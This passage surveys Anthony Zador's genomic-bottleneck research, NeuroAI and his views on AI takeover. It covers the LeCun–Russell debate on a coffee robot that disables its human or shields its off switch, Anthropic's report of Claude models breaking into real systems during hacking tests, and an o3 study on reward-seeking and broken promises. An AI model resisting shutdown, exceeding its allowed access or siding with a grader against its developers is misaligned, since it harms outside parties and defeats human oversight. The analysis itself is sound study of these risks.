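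The two networks take turns to train. The p-network starts with random weights and practises the task briefly. The g-network then learns to predict the resulting weights, which it can do only approximately because it is so small. Its predictions replace the p-network's weights, the p-network practises again, and the cycle repeats. For the first task, Shuvaev and colleagues ran 500 cycles. They wrote the overall aim as minimising

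J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where G is the artificial genome, E₀ is the p-network's error before it has any practice of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much size matters compared with error. In practice, they chose a size for the g-network and then reduced the error as far as they could.

The first task was to recognise handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST. The p-network had 636,010 parameters, and g-networks with a total of 1,973 parameters could generate a version of it that was right 94 per cent of the time at the outset. A harder task used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on either task.

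| Task | Compression | Accuracy before p-network training | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the team shuffled the digit network's weights, its accuracy fell to chance. The g-network had therefore captured how the connections were arranged, as well as the right mix of strong and weak ones.

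"Before training" applies only to the final p-network. Its g-network had already been through hundreds of cycles with images of the same kind, so the p-network benefits from earlier learning just as a newborn spider benefits from the lives of its ancestors. The method shows that a very small file can hold most of what a network has learned, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of data needed.

The method also worked for video games, where a network learns by trial and error. In BeamRider, a shooting game, the p-network played almost perfectly from the start, even after about 3,500-fold compression. In HalfCheetah, a simulated animal earns reward for moving forward. Ordinary training often produced tricks such as tumbling on its head or sliding along on its back. Networks generated by a g-network ran normally, although compression was only 4.9-fold. When the team made gravity 50 per cent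 stronger, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the generated networks recovered much faster because they had no tricks to unlearn. This fits Zador's idea that a bottleneck discourages overfitting, though the learning curves come from only four training runs.

Tests on new image tasks gave mixed results. A g-network trained on digits slightly slowed the p-network when it learned to recognise clothing. Shuvaev and colleagues suspected that both tasks were too simple to require general knowledge of images. Moving from the colour photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better. A network with random weights needed about 20 passes through the house-number data to learn the task. Starting with all the weights from the photograph task cut this to one pass, and starting with the g-network's compressed version of those weights did equally well with 92 times fewer parameters. When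 the team transferred only the first layer, which detects simple features, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

Zador later told Middlebrooks that the compressed representations "led to better transfer learning", which is true of the early layers and of the cheetah but not of the method in general. The team was also surprised to find that compression didn't make a network learn its original task any faster, but only started it further along the same learning curve. This counts against the 2019 essay, which had presented the bottleneck as a way to build networks that can learn rapidly.

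A thousandfold compression is also far short of the 600,000-fold compression that the human brain seems to need. Shuvaev and colleagues argued that their method should scale well because labels grow slowly, from 10 digits for a thousand neurons to only 30 for a billion, but they didn't test networks that large. They also acknowledged that their procedure is biologically unrealistic, because it writes what each p-network learns back into its genome, and animals don't pass on learned skills this way.

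### Cell types and growth rules

Zador developed a second version with Blake Richards that is closer to anatomy. The artificial genome in the first version fixed the weight of every connection. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the new one stores probability distributions from which each new network draws its weights. Zador said the rules apply to cell types, so two networks with the same genome would differ in detail but share an overall plan. BARseq had also linked some projection patterns to particular types of neuron.

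Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) proposes, as future work, deriving the connections between cell types from a few genes. For 100 cell types and 10 genes, three tables totaling 2,100 numbers (100 × 10, 10 × 10 and 10 × 100) would replace one table of 10,000. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies a bottleneck to networks made of modules with internal feedback. On two tasks, the generated networks performed as well as directly trained ones, and their weights were far more compressible.

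Zador had moved on to studying development, or how a single cell becomes an animal. He had avoided the subject for years because it seemed like "a pretty uninteresting list of molecules". Dogs helped change his mind. A Chihuahua weighs a few pounds and a Great Dane about 200, but they can interbreed, so nearly the same genetic instructions must build a brain that can learn to control either body. When his group trained simulated animals to walk and then changed their bodies by 10 or 20 per cent, the controllers failed. He suspects that a growing animal solves a series of easier problems, each of which prepares it for the next. If engineers could find such a series in simulation, a new robot might follow it to learn the quirks of its own body. In 2024 he said he had made no progress on this.

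With Stan Kerstjens, a postdoctoral researcher, he was also trying to grow networks by applying simple rules repeatedly. Kerstjens, Florian Engert, Rodney Douglas and Zador have since published a theory of how real brains might do it. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's article *A new theory of brain development*, the theory addresses how some 170 billion cells can organise themselves when each has only local information, and it proposes that they rely on their ancestry. *Constructive connectomics*, a 2022 paper on the same idea, explains that cells keep traces of their ancestors' gene activity. An early ancestor's descendants are spread over a large part of the brain, while a recent ancestor's occupy a small part. Together the traces work like a postal address, with a country, a town and a street, and a growing axon could use them to find its way. To support the theory, the group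 tracked the activity of thousands of genes in zebrafish brains. The laboratory expects the theory, which so far covers only animals, to matter for AI as well.

Networks grown from a single simulated cell exist, but their results so far are modest. *Structure as Computation* (2026) reports one with 85 neurons that passed 90 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits after one round of training. Digits are an easy test, and ordinary small networks do about as well. On the colour photographs, the grown network reached only about 41 per cent, while Shuvaev's network reached 76 per cent before training.

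### NeuroAI and the embodied Turing test

By this time Zador was arguing for a field of such research. Cat Donaldson, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor, persuaded him to call it NeuroAI because his funding proposals kept repeating clumsy phrases about the intersection of neuroscience and AI. NeuroAI includes both using neuroscience to improve AI and using AI to model the brain. In autumn 2024 he was helping to organise several meetings on the subject, including NAISys (From Neuroscience to Artificially Intelligent Systems), a Cold Spring Harbor conference that brings together neuroscience and AI researchers, much as Cosyne did with theorists and experimentalists.

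In the field's manifesto, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) called for large investment in the field and proposed a goal to organise it. The paper has 27 authors, including LeCun, Sejnowski, Solla and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning. The proposed goal extends Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if it can pass for a human in written conversation. To pass their "embodied Turing test", an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, must behave so much like the real one that nobody can tell them apart. The task depends on the species, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees.

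They proposed to work up through the animals that neuroscientists know best, from worms and flies to fish, rodents and primates. Laboratories already have detailed recordings of how these animals move, models of their muscles and skeletons, and partial maps of their wiring, all of which could go into a simulated mouse. They hoped that a system that had mastered one species would need only small changes to handle another, and perhaps eventually people.

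Zador and colleagues also expected neuroscience to have practical benefits, including making AI more flexible and energy-efficient. Without that flexibility, a self-driving car that has learned to avoid falling crates may treat an empty plastic bag as equally dangerous. Training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a human brain, which uses about 20 watts, for some 5,700 years. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because one trained model can serve millions of people.

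The test is ambiguous because the manifesto sometimes requires an animal's level of skill and sometimes requires behaviour that observers can't distinguish from the animal's. A machine that built better dams than any beaver would pass the first version and fail the second. Much of the disagreement between Zador and his critics is about whether engineers should care about the second version.

### Whether AI still needs neuroscience

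Brain research clearly helped AI in the past. Zador's usual example is the convolutional network, which looks for the same features at every position in an image, an idea inspired by studies of the cat's visual cortex. Transformers, the networks behind ChatGPT and other large language models, fit his argument less well. In 2022 he and his co-authors wrote that the brain's attention mechanisms had loosely inspired "attention-based" networks, the family that includes transformers. Two years later he told Middlebrooks that transformers have "very little resemblance to anything that I expect to find in the brain". He called them almost a counterexample to NeuroAI and attributed their success to how well they suit current computer chips. Even brain-inspired designs can differ considerably from the brain. *The neuroscience of transformers* points out that the cortex has many feedback and sideways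 connections, while early convolutional networks mostly passed signals in one direction.

Zador also used to insist that no language model could be any good without grounding, or experience of the physical world, and he argued the point with people at Google and DeepMind who were already using such models. "Yes, I was wrong," he said in 2024. For a while he could stump ChatGPT by asking about shoelaces made from uncooked spaghetti, but GPT-4 explained the problem at length. He concluded that language is a largely closed system, in which words alone are enough to answer almost any question put in words.

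The mistake affects more than one forecast. In 2019 Zador expected AI to match a mouse first, and thought human intelligence might then be only a small step away, because language and reasoning are recent additions to a very old foundation. AI developers instead built systems that use language without that foundation. Zador answers that language is a tiny part of what people do, and that the abilities evolution refined over 500 million years are still the hard ones. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2019 about nest-building and loading dishwashers, but it drops the idea that a machine would need those abilities to reason well.

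Critics go further and say AI can now do without the brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that digital computers allow a richer range of mathematical operations than living neurons do, and that AI advances at the pace of computing while neuroscience advances slowly. Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra analysed citations between the two fields in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) and found a growing but narrow link. AI mostly gives neuroscience tools, and much of what it takes from neuroscience is classical ideas. Duarte thinks the actual machinery of recent AI owes surprisingly little to neuroscience.

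People who make this objection often compare brains to birds and AI to aeroplanes. Birds may have inspired flight, they say, but nobody designs an airliner by studying them. LeCun likes to answer that aerospace engineers do study birds, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* adds that the Wright brothers did too. Zador instead replies that AI has a different goal from aviation. A 747 carries more than any bird, but it can't swoop silently through a forest or pluck a fish from the water. In AI, he told Middlebrooks, "We define success as building the most birdlike bird we can." If the goal is a machine that can do whatever a person does, he thinks engineers should find out how people do it by studying animals.

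This is a good answer to anyone who wants an artificial person, but many users want the 747. The answer also assumes that similar behaviour requires similar machinery. In 2019 Zador wrote that general intelligence is so closely tied to human abilities that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it". But by his own account, transformers now produce fluent human language with a structure nothing like a brain's. He is more convincing about mistakes. A self-driving car might have fewer accidents than people do and still occasionally hit a child whom any driver would have seen. The public would find that hard to accept, so it may be important for machines to fail in ways people understand.

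David Sussillo, who co-wrote the manifesto, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and has held an academic post at Stanford. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), he discussed how the two fields had diverged and where they might still meet. According to the article, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term. This outlook is more patient than the manifesto's, which presented NeuroAI as a way to accelerate progress.

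In autumn 2024, Zador said that without some really new ideas, current approaches to AI "may asymptote before we get to where we want", meaning that progress could level off. He guessed that fewer than 1 per cent of people at NeurIPS were interested in what neuroscience might contribute, and he agreed that people building commercial language models had no reason to learn it. He was betting on benefits 5 to 10 years away.

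Two years later, progress in language, mathematics and programming shows no sign of levelling off. By late 2026 large models could prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This counts against the bet in its broad form, but it is much weaker evidence about physical skill. Zador's own standard there was a robot that washes his dishes, doesn't step on him and does something sensible if the house catches fire. He would lose the narrower bet too if current methods produced a household robot that could do all this in an unfamiliar home.

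## His public views on AI takeover and alignment

Zador's case for NeuroAI is that AI lacks much of what evolution gave animals. He has also argued that AI is less dangerous than many people fear because it lacks one of those things, an instinct to survive. In September 2019, he and LeCun made this argument in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a short Scientific American essay against the idea that intelligent machines will turn on people and take over the world.

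### The argument from evolution

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, intelligence is only a means, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't give it an urge to dominate.

Animals get their goals from natural selection, which favoured creatures that survived and reproduced, so even the simplest nervous systems have instincts to do both. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain rank and have more offspring. Zador and LeCun think this history leads people to confuse intelligence with a desire for power. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. Zador and LeCun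 conclude that an AI would not want to take over the world, even if it were sentient.

The step about animals is the most secure part of the argument and the only one that rests on neuroscience and evolutionary biology. It also agrees with Zador's view that the genome encodes most animal behaviour. The definition of intelligence is a philosophical choice, and the claim that AI escaped selection is about engineering. Zador's own phrase "supervised evolution", from earlier in 2019, makes that claim less clear, because training keeps the weights that score well, much as evolution keeps the genes that leave descendants. A network's score doesn't usually depend on its survival, which supports the essay, but training could still produce drives that nobody intended.

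Zador and LeCun cite elephants and orangutans as evidence that animals can be intelligent without seeking dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over them. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

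The elephants are the best of these examples because males and females of the same species are presumably about equally intelligent yet behave differently. But the comparison shows only that intelligence isn't enough to produce a desire for rank, so a machine might still seek control for another reason.

In the essay, Zador and LeCun thought that people would almost certainly turn AI into a weapon, and they cited a prediction that it could eventually displace 47 per cent of US jobs. They also worried about inequality, failures in systems that lives depend on, and unforeseen risks. They could imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting World War III, but they wrote that "the robots will remain under our command". A machine's lack of an urge to dominate doesn't establish that it will remain under human command, because it can escape control without wanting power for its own sake.

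### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, where several well-known AI researchers argued about it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. A commenter, Elliot Olds, raised instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. His example was an AI whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It would resist shutdown because it could make no more money once it was off. Such an agent could do great harm without wanting to dominate anyone, just as people have cleared much of the orangutans' forest for farmland without wanting to dominate orangutans.

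Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the point with a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that lead, with certain probabilities, to new situations and rewards. In Russell's model, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it succeeds, but the robot has a button that disables the human.

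Russell gave no figures, but suppose that the coffee is worth 1 and that the human has a 1 per cent chance of switching the robot off. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

If the robot presses the button first, it is sure to deliver the coffee, so its expected reward is 1. The best plan is therefore to disable the human if there is any chance, however small, of being switched off. The calculation includes no fear, ambition or survival instinct, and staying on matters only because the robot can't fetch coffee when it is off.

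Zador questioned whether disabling the human was the best plan. Other people might retaliate, he wrote, or build "protector robots" to stop robots from killing. If an attack carries a 5 per cent chance that someone stops the robot, its expected reward falls to 0.95, and the robot does better to leave the human alone. But the better choice depends on which risk is greater. If the human had a 10 per cent chance of switching the robot off, leaving the human alone would be worth only 0.90, and the robot would attack. A robot strong or stealthy enough to avoid retaliation would also attack.

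LeCun relied mainly on "safeguard terms", which are penalties in the objective function for bad behaviour. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave them out, and compared an AI without safeguards to a car without brakes. In this example, a penalty of 0.5 for harming a person would reduce the value of disabling the human to 0.5, and any penalty above 0.01 would be enough.

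Zador also argued that an all-powerful robot would be unlikely to kill people to survive because it would have countless other options, such as putting an impenetrable "forcefield" around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent, so he thought Zador had conceded the point by suggesting the forcefield.

| The robot's plan | Russell's model | 5% risk of retaliation for an attack | Penalty of 0.5 for harming a person |
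|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the human | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Shield the off switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shielding the switch injures nobody, so it avoids the penalty. If it also provokes no retaliation, it does better in every column than leaving the human alone. Designers could add a penalty for shielding the switch, but they would also have to think of every other way to avoid shutdown.

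LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a robot fetching a single cup, but not of Olds's stock trader, whose task never ends. LeCun wanted people to be able to add new terms to the objective when a machine misbehaved. But a change that stops the robot fetching coffee is as bad, by its current objective, as being switched off, so the robot has the same reason to resist it. If all else failed, he expected a second machine with similar computing power, built solely to neutralise the rogue one, to win every time.

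### How the debate ended

Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether competent people would give a powerful machine a bad objective. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, while LeCun thought it showed that people notice bad side effects and correct them. Both readings fit the facts, but Yoshua Bengio, who had been moderating the discussion, pointed out that as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

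Zador compared Russell's problem to finding two numbers that add up to 4, and the killer robot to the answer 642 and −638, which is correct but not "natural or likely or good". He thought people fixate on killing because it is one of their own habits. The analogy leaves out the part of the model that worried Russell. All pairs that add up to 4 are equally correct, but in the model disabling the human scores higher than leaving the human alone, and an optimiser looks for the highest score.

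Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people can solve value misalignment, the gap between a machine's objectives and what people want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. Bengio considered success plausible but uncertain. He also worried that someone foolish or power-hungry might release a dangerous AI even if others knew how to build safe ones.

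Zador agreed with much of this summary and acknowledged that value alignment was important and "not a solved problem". He expected AI to have profound effects on society, some of them bad, and gave social media as an example of a technology whose consequences had surprised him. But he regarded killer robots as a distraction from more serious issues, except perhaps as a metaphor for everything frightening about AI. His concession about alignment weakens the essay's claim that robots will stay under human command, because if nobody yet knows how to align a machine's values, the fact that it didn't evolve gives little assurance that it will obey.

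Alex Turner, who was then trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence, later criticised both sides as confused. He objected to the reasoning in the essay's subheading, arguing that even if evolution produces survival instincts, it doesn't follow that something that never evolved will lack them. He thought Zador and LeCun did have one good point in asking why an AI's objective, which people choose, must reward seeking power.

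Turner thought the debaters should have specified the agent's environment and the range of objectives it might have. They could then have asked how likely seeking power is to be the best plan, or how likely an AI would be to learn to do it. Russell's model shows only that disabling the human is best for one objective in one setting. Zador came closer to addressing Turner's question when he guessed that killing all humans would be the best strategy in almost no scenarios. But he didn't say which scenarios he was counting, and a machine can gain a lot of power without killing everyone.

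### Balancing many objectives

Five years later, Zador told Middlebrooks that alignment was "in some sense, the most fundamental" of three questions on which he hoped biology could help AI. He used the word to mean balancing many objectives within one agent, whereas AI researchers usually use it to mean making a system's goals and behaviour fit what people want.

Engineers often combine objectives by giving each a weight, written λ (lambda), and adding them up:

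total = λ₁ × objective 1 + λ₂ × objective 2 + …

Zador called this "a very impoverished way of representing objectives" and said it was brittle. In the coffee robot example, a penalty of 0.5 protects the human when one cup is at stake. But if the robot has 100 cups to deliver and faces a 1 per cent chance that the human will switch it off before it starts, leaving the human alone is worth 99, while disabling the human is worth 100 − 0.5, or 99.5, so the penalty is too small. With a huge penalty, the robot might refuse to move at all, because moving around a kitchen always carries a slight risk of hurting someone.

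Animals have to be good at such trade-offs. Even a very hungry animal stops looking for food and flees if a predator appears. Each of an animal's main objectives breaks down into smaller ones, and social animals also have social objectives that can be as powerful as hunger. Evolution can add a new objective that works with the old ones. Zador said he didn't think anyone knew how biology does this. He expected researchers to understand how difficult it is only when they tried to build agents with many objectives.

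His criticism applies directly to the safeguard terms that LeCun proposed in 2019, and makes them harder to rely on as a defence. Zador had agreed with most of LeCun's reply to Russell that year. But here he was talking about how to build useful robots, and he didn't mention Russell or the 2019 essay. He also didn't withdraw the claim that AI lacks an evolved urge to dominate.

Middlebrooks asked why anyone would want a machine with all the competing drives of an animal. Zador answered that a robot's objectives would be very different from ours, and that only the method of trading them off needed to carry over. Survival could matter much less to a robot than to a person. An ant, for example, readily sacrifices itself for its colony. But he didn't want a robot to wander into a lava pit, so he was now asking designers to build in a little self-preservation, whose absence the 2019 essay had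 treated as a safeguard. How safe such a robot is would depend on how well they balance self-preservation against its other objectives.

Zador is also the last of 15 authors on *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long research roadmap that focuses on future autonomous systems and includes among its concerns that people could lose control of advanced agents with harmful goals. One proposal is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities it works to minimise, partly by reasoning backwards from behaviour. Zador discussed a similar idea with Middlebrooks. The roadmap also warns against copying the whole brain, since humans wage war and are easily manipulated, and recommends that engineers imitate only selected features. The original version, from November 2024, did not list Zador, so his authorship shows that he supports the programme but doesn't show that he wrote its account of the risks.

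His more recent public statements have dealt mostly with what AI can't do. In a 2025 talk at Stony Brook University, covered in SBU News' *Mind Brain Lecture*, he discussed vision systems that mistake a cow on a beach for a camel and the lack of dishwashing robots. The article doesn't mention takeover. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop he took part in, his laboratory aims to make AI safer, better aligned and more energy-efficient.

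In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a follow-up paper from April, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI systems have no genuine sense of values or of right and wrong. Their section on ethics and safety covers machines that manipulate people, the difficulty of certifying systems that keep learning, and robots that can act physically, but it doesn't discuss takeover.

The April paper offers an alternative to weighted sums. Spinal reflexes pull a hand away from pain without waiting for the brain to weigh the costs. Zador and his co-authors proposed giving robots similar reflexes, triggered by force, pressure or temperature, to protect both the robots and the people around them. Lower levels of control would have formal safety guarantees, while higher levels would learn. A fixed limit of this kind holds however much the robot could gain by crossing it. But it works only for dangers that the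 sensors can detect, and a robot shielding its off switch would not trigger a pain reflex.

### Harm without a drive to dominate

LeCun also told Russell that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent its own strategies in the real world. AI agents now work by themselves for hours, and their behaviour is some evidence about the essay's claims.

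In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems while being tested on their hacking skills. The models had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

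In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to a public software library. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

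Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly dismissed signs that its surroundings were real, and in later reruns it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. The models therefore caused harm without a drive to dominate. The search for money and accounts also resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the model needed them only to complete its task. But the task was itself a cyberattack, so the case is weak evidence about what a model would do when given a harmless task such as fetching coffee.

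The incidents also bear on LeCun's confidence in specialised guard machines. Anthropic ran these tests without its usual safeguards and later found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

A July 2026 experiment is a more direct test of the essay's claim that AI will serve whatever goals people set for it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of its training. This training rewarded success on tasks, as judged by an automated grader, and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader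 rewards, since both usually lead to the same behavior.

To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other set, the two preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

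The late version tended to side with the grader when the grader conflicted with its developers' goals, though it was not trying to dominate anyone. Further training had strengthened this tendency without natural selection. The result may not apply to released models, which also go through safety training. Højmark and colleagues also point out that their measure can't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. It might treat approval as an end in itself, or as a way to avoid modification and gain influence later. The second motive would be much closer to what Russell feared.
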